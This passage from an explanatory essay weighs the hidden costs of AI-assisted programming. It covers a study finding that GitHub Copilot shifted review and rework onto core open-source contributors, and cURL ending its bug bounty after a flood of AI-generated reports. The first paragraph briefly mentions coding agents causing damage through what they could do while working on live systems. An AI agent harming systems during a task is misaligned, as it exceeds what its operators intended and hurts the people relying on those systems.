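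None of these is a confirmed case of faulty AI-written code that passed review and failed later. The closest example is Newport's anonymous engineer, whose AI-built features crashed his company's product twice. In the other cases, the damage came from bad advice or from what an agent was able to do while it worked, so reviewing the finished code wouldn't have prevented it. An engineer who lets an agent access live systems should include such accidents in mL. The reports don't help her estimate m, because they don't include the number of AI-assisted changes that caused no trouble.

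### When someone else pays

The engineer who saves 14 minutes on the filter may never have to fix its faults. At the retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied, the average engineer had been there for 1.4 years, so someone else may well be maintaining the code by the time it causes problems. A company at least benefits from the time saved, even if it has to fix the code later. In an open-source project, a volunteer can save an hour by submitting a model's draft, but a maintainer who gained nothing from that saving has to review and correct it.

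In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in Microsoft's open-source projects after the preview of GitHub Copilot in June 2021. The preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. They compared 1,660 projects in those languages with 1,095 in others, such as Java and C++, over the year before and the year after. They also followed 1,699 individual contributors and classed the quarter with the most commits before the preview as core contributors.

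| Group | Change after the preview |
|---|---|
| Least active contributors | 43.5% more commits and 17.7% more pull requests |
| Core contributors | 19% fewer commits and 6.5% more reviews |
| Projects as a whole | 2.4% more rework |

Rework here means commits that people added to a pull request after submitting it, usually because a reviewer asked for changes. The 2.4% figure is adjusted for the larger number of pull requests, so each one apparently needed slightly more correction than before.

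This pattern fits the idea that newcomers wrote more code and experienced people had to check it. But the extra reviews seem too few to explain the whole drop in the core contributors' own work. Suppose a core contributor used to spend four hours a day coding and two reviewing. If her coding time fell by the same percentage as her commits, she would code about 46 minutes less a day, while 6.5% more reviewing would take only eight minutes. Either each review took much longer, or she also cut back for other reasons.

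Xu and colleagues couldn't see who used Copilot, and access to the preview was limited. Their comparison therefore assumes that Python and JavaScript projects would otherwise have followed the same trend as Java and C++ projects. Copilot was also only an autocomplete tool then. With a coding agent, someone who has barely looked at a project can submit a complete change to it, so the burden on maintainers could be much larger now, unless the agent's code needs less correction.

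In January 2026, cURL, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers without giving them anything useful to fix. A person can produce such a report in minutes, but a maintainer has to investigate it before rejecting it, since ignoring a real flaw could do serious damage. Without the rewards, people have less reason to send in reports they haven't checked, but also less reason to look for real flaws. The project may therefore save reviewing time now but learn about some flaws later than it would have.
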